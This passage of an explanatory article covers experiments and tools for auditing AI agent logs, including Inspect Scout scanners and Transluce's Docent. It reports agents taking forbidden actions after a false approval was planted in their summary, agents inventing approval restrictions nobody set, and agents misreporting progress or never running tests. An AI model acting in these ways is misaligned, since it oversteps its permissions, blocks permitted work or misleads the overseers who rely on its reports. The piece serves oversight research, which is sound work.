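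Adding a correction to a summary works less well than removing the false sentence. When Chu planted a false approval in the summary, agents took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. That fell to 42 runs when the true permissions were added at the end of the summary, and to one when the false sentence was replaced with filler.

Many of the invented restrictions probably arose before the agent wrote its summary, from a vague line in its instructions: "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with a line stating that only the rules and the user's request can require approval. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents asked for necessary approvals about as often as before. The new line would be risky where some requirements aren't written down.

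### Tracing findings to particular messages

People who test agents have to check thousands of logs, using tools that also write summaries. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built one such tool, Inspect Scout, with Meridian Labs. It runs *scanners*, programs or prompted language models that look for one kind of behaviour in each log. According to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, this kind of analysis can show whether a model misreports its progress or leaves out important information.

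Scout numbers the messages in a log, much as LongCite numbers sentences, and turns the numbers a model cites into links to the original messages (Meridian Labs, *Scanner Tools*). *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends requiring such citations because scanners sometimes report content that clearly isn't in the log. The requirement reduces these errors and shows a person which messages to check.

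They also advise comparing every scanner's results with human labels, including labels for logs in which the scanner found nothing. Their example is a scanner that detects when an agent refuses a task. On 400 labelled samples, it distinguished refusals from other behaviour almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.998. But refusals are fairly easy to recognize, and a researcher on the project labelled the samples. The adjudicator that matched human judgments on only 56% of claims had a harder task, so a scanner that scores well on one behaviour still needs to be checked against human labels for another.

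Docent, from the research organization Transluce, turns a user's description of a behaviour into detailed criteria, which human experts can review before anyone relies on them (Schwettmann, 2025, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*). A model then applies the criteria to each log separately, and a later step can group the results. Transluce also lets people attach their own labels and comments to the logs.

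A Docent report includes a plan showing each step of the analysis, so a user can trace a claim back to the sessions behind it. Transluce's *docent agent* warns, however, that a step can cite only the items it received directly. Citations can therefore end at an intermediate summary, as can also happen when a system summarizes a long document in pieces.

Evidence that something didn't happen is harder to cite. No single message shows that an agent never ran the tests, so a link to L7 in the invented session would show only what the agent did instead. To confirm the finding, a person or program has to check every command in the log and recognize every way of running that project's tests.
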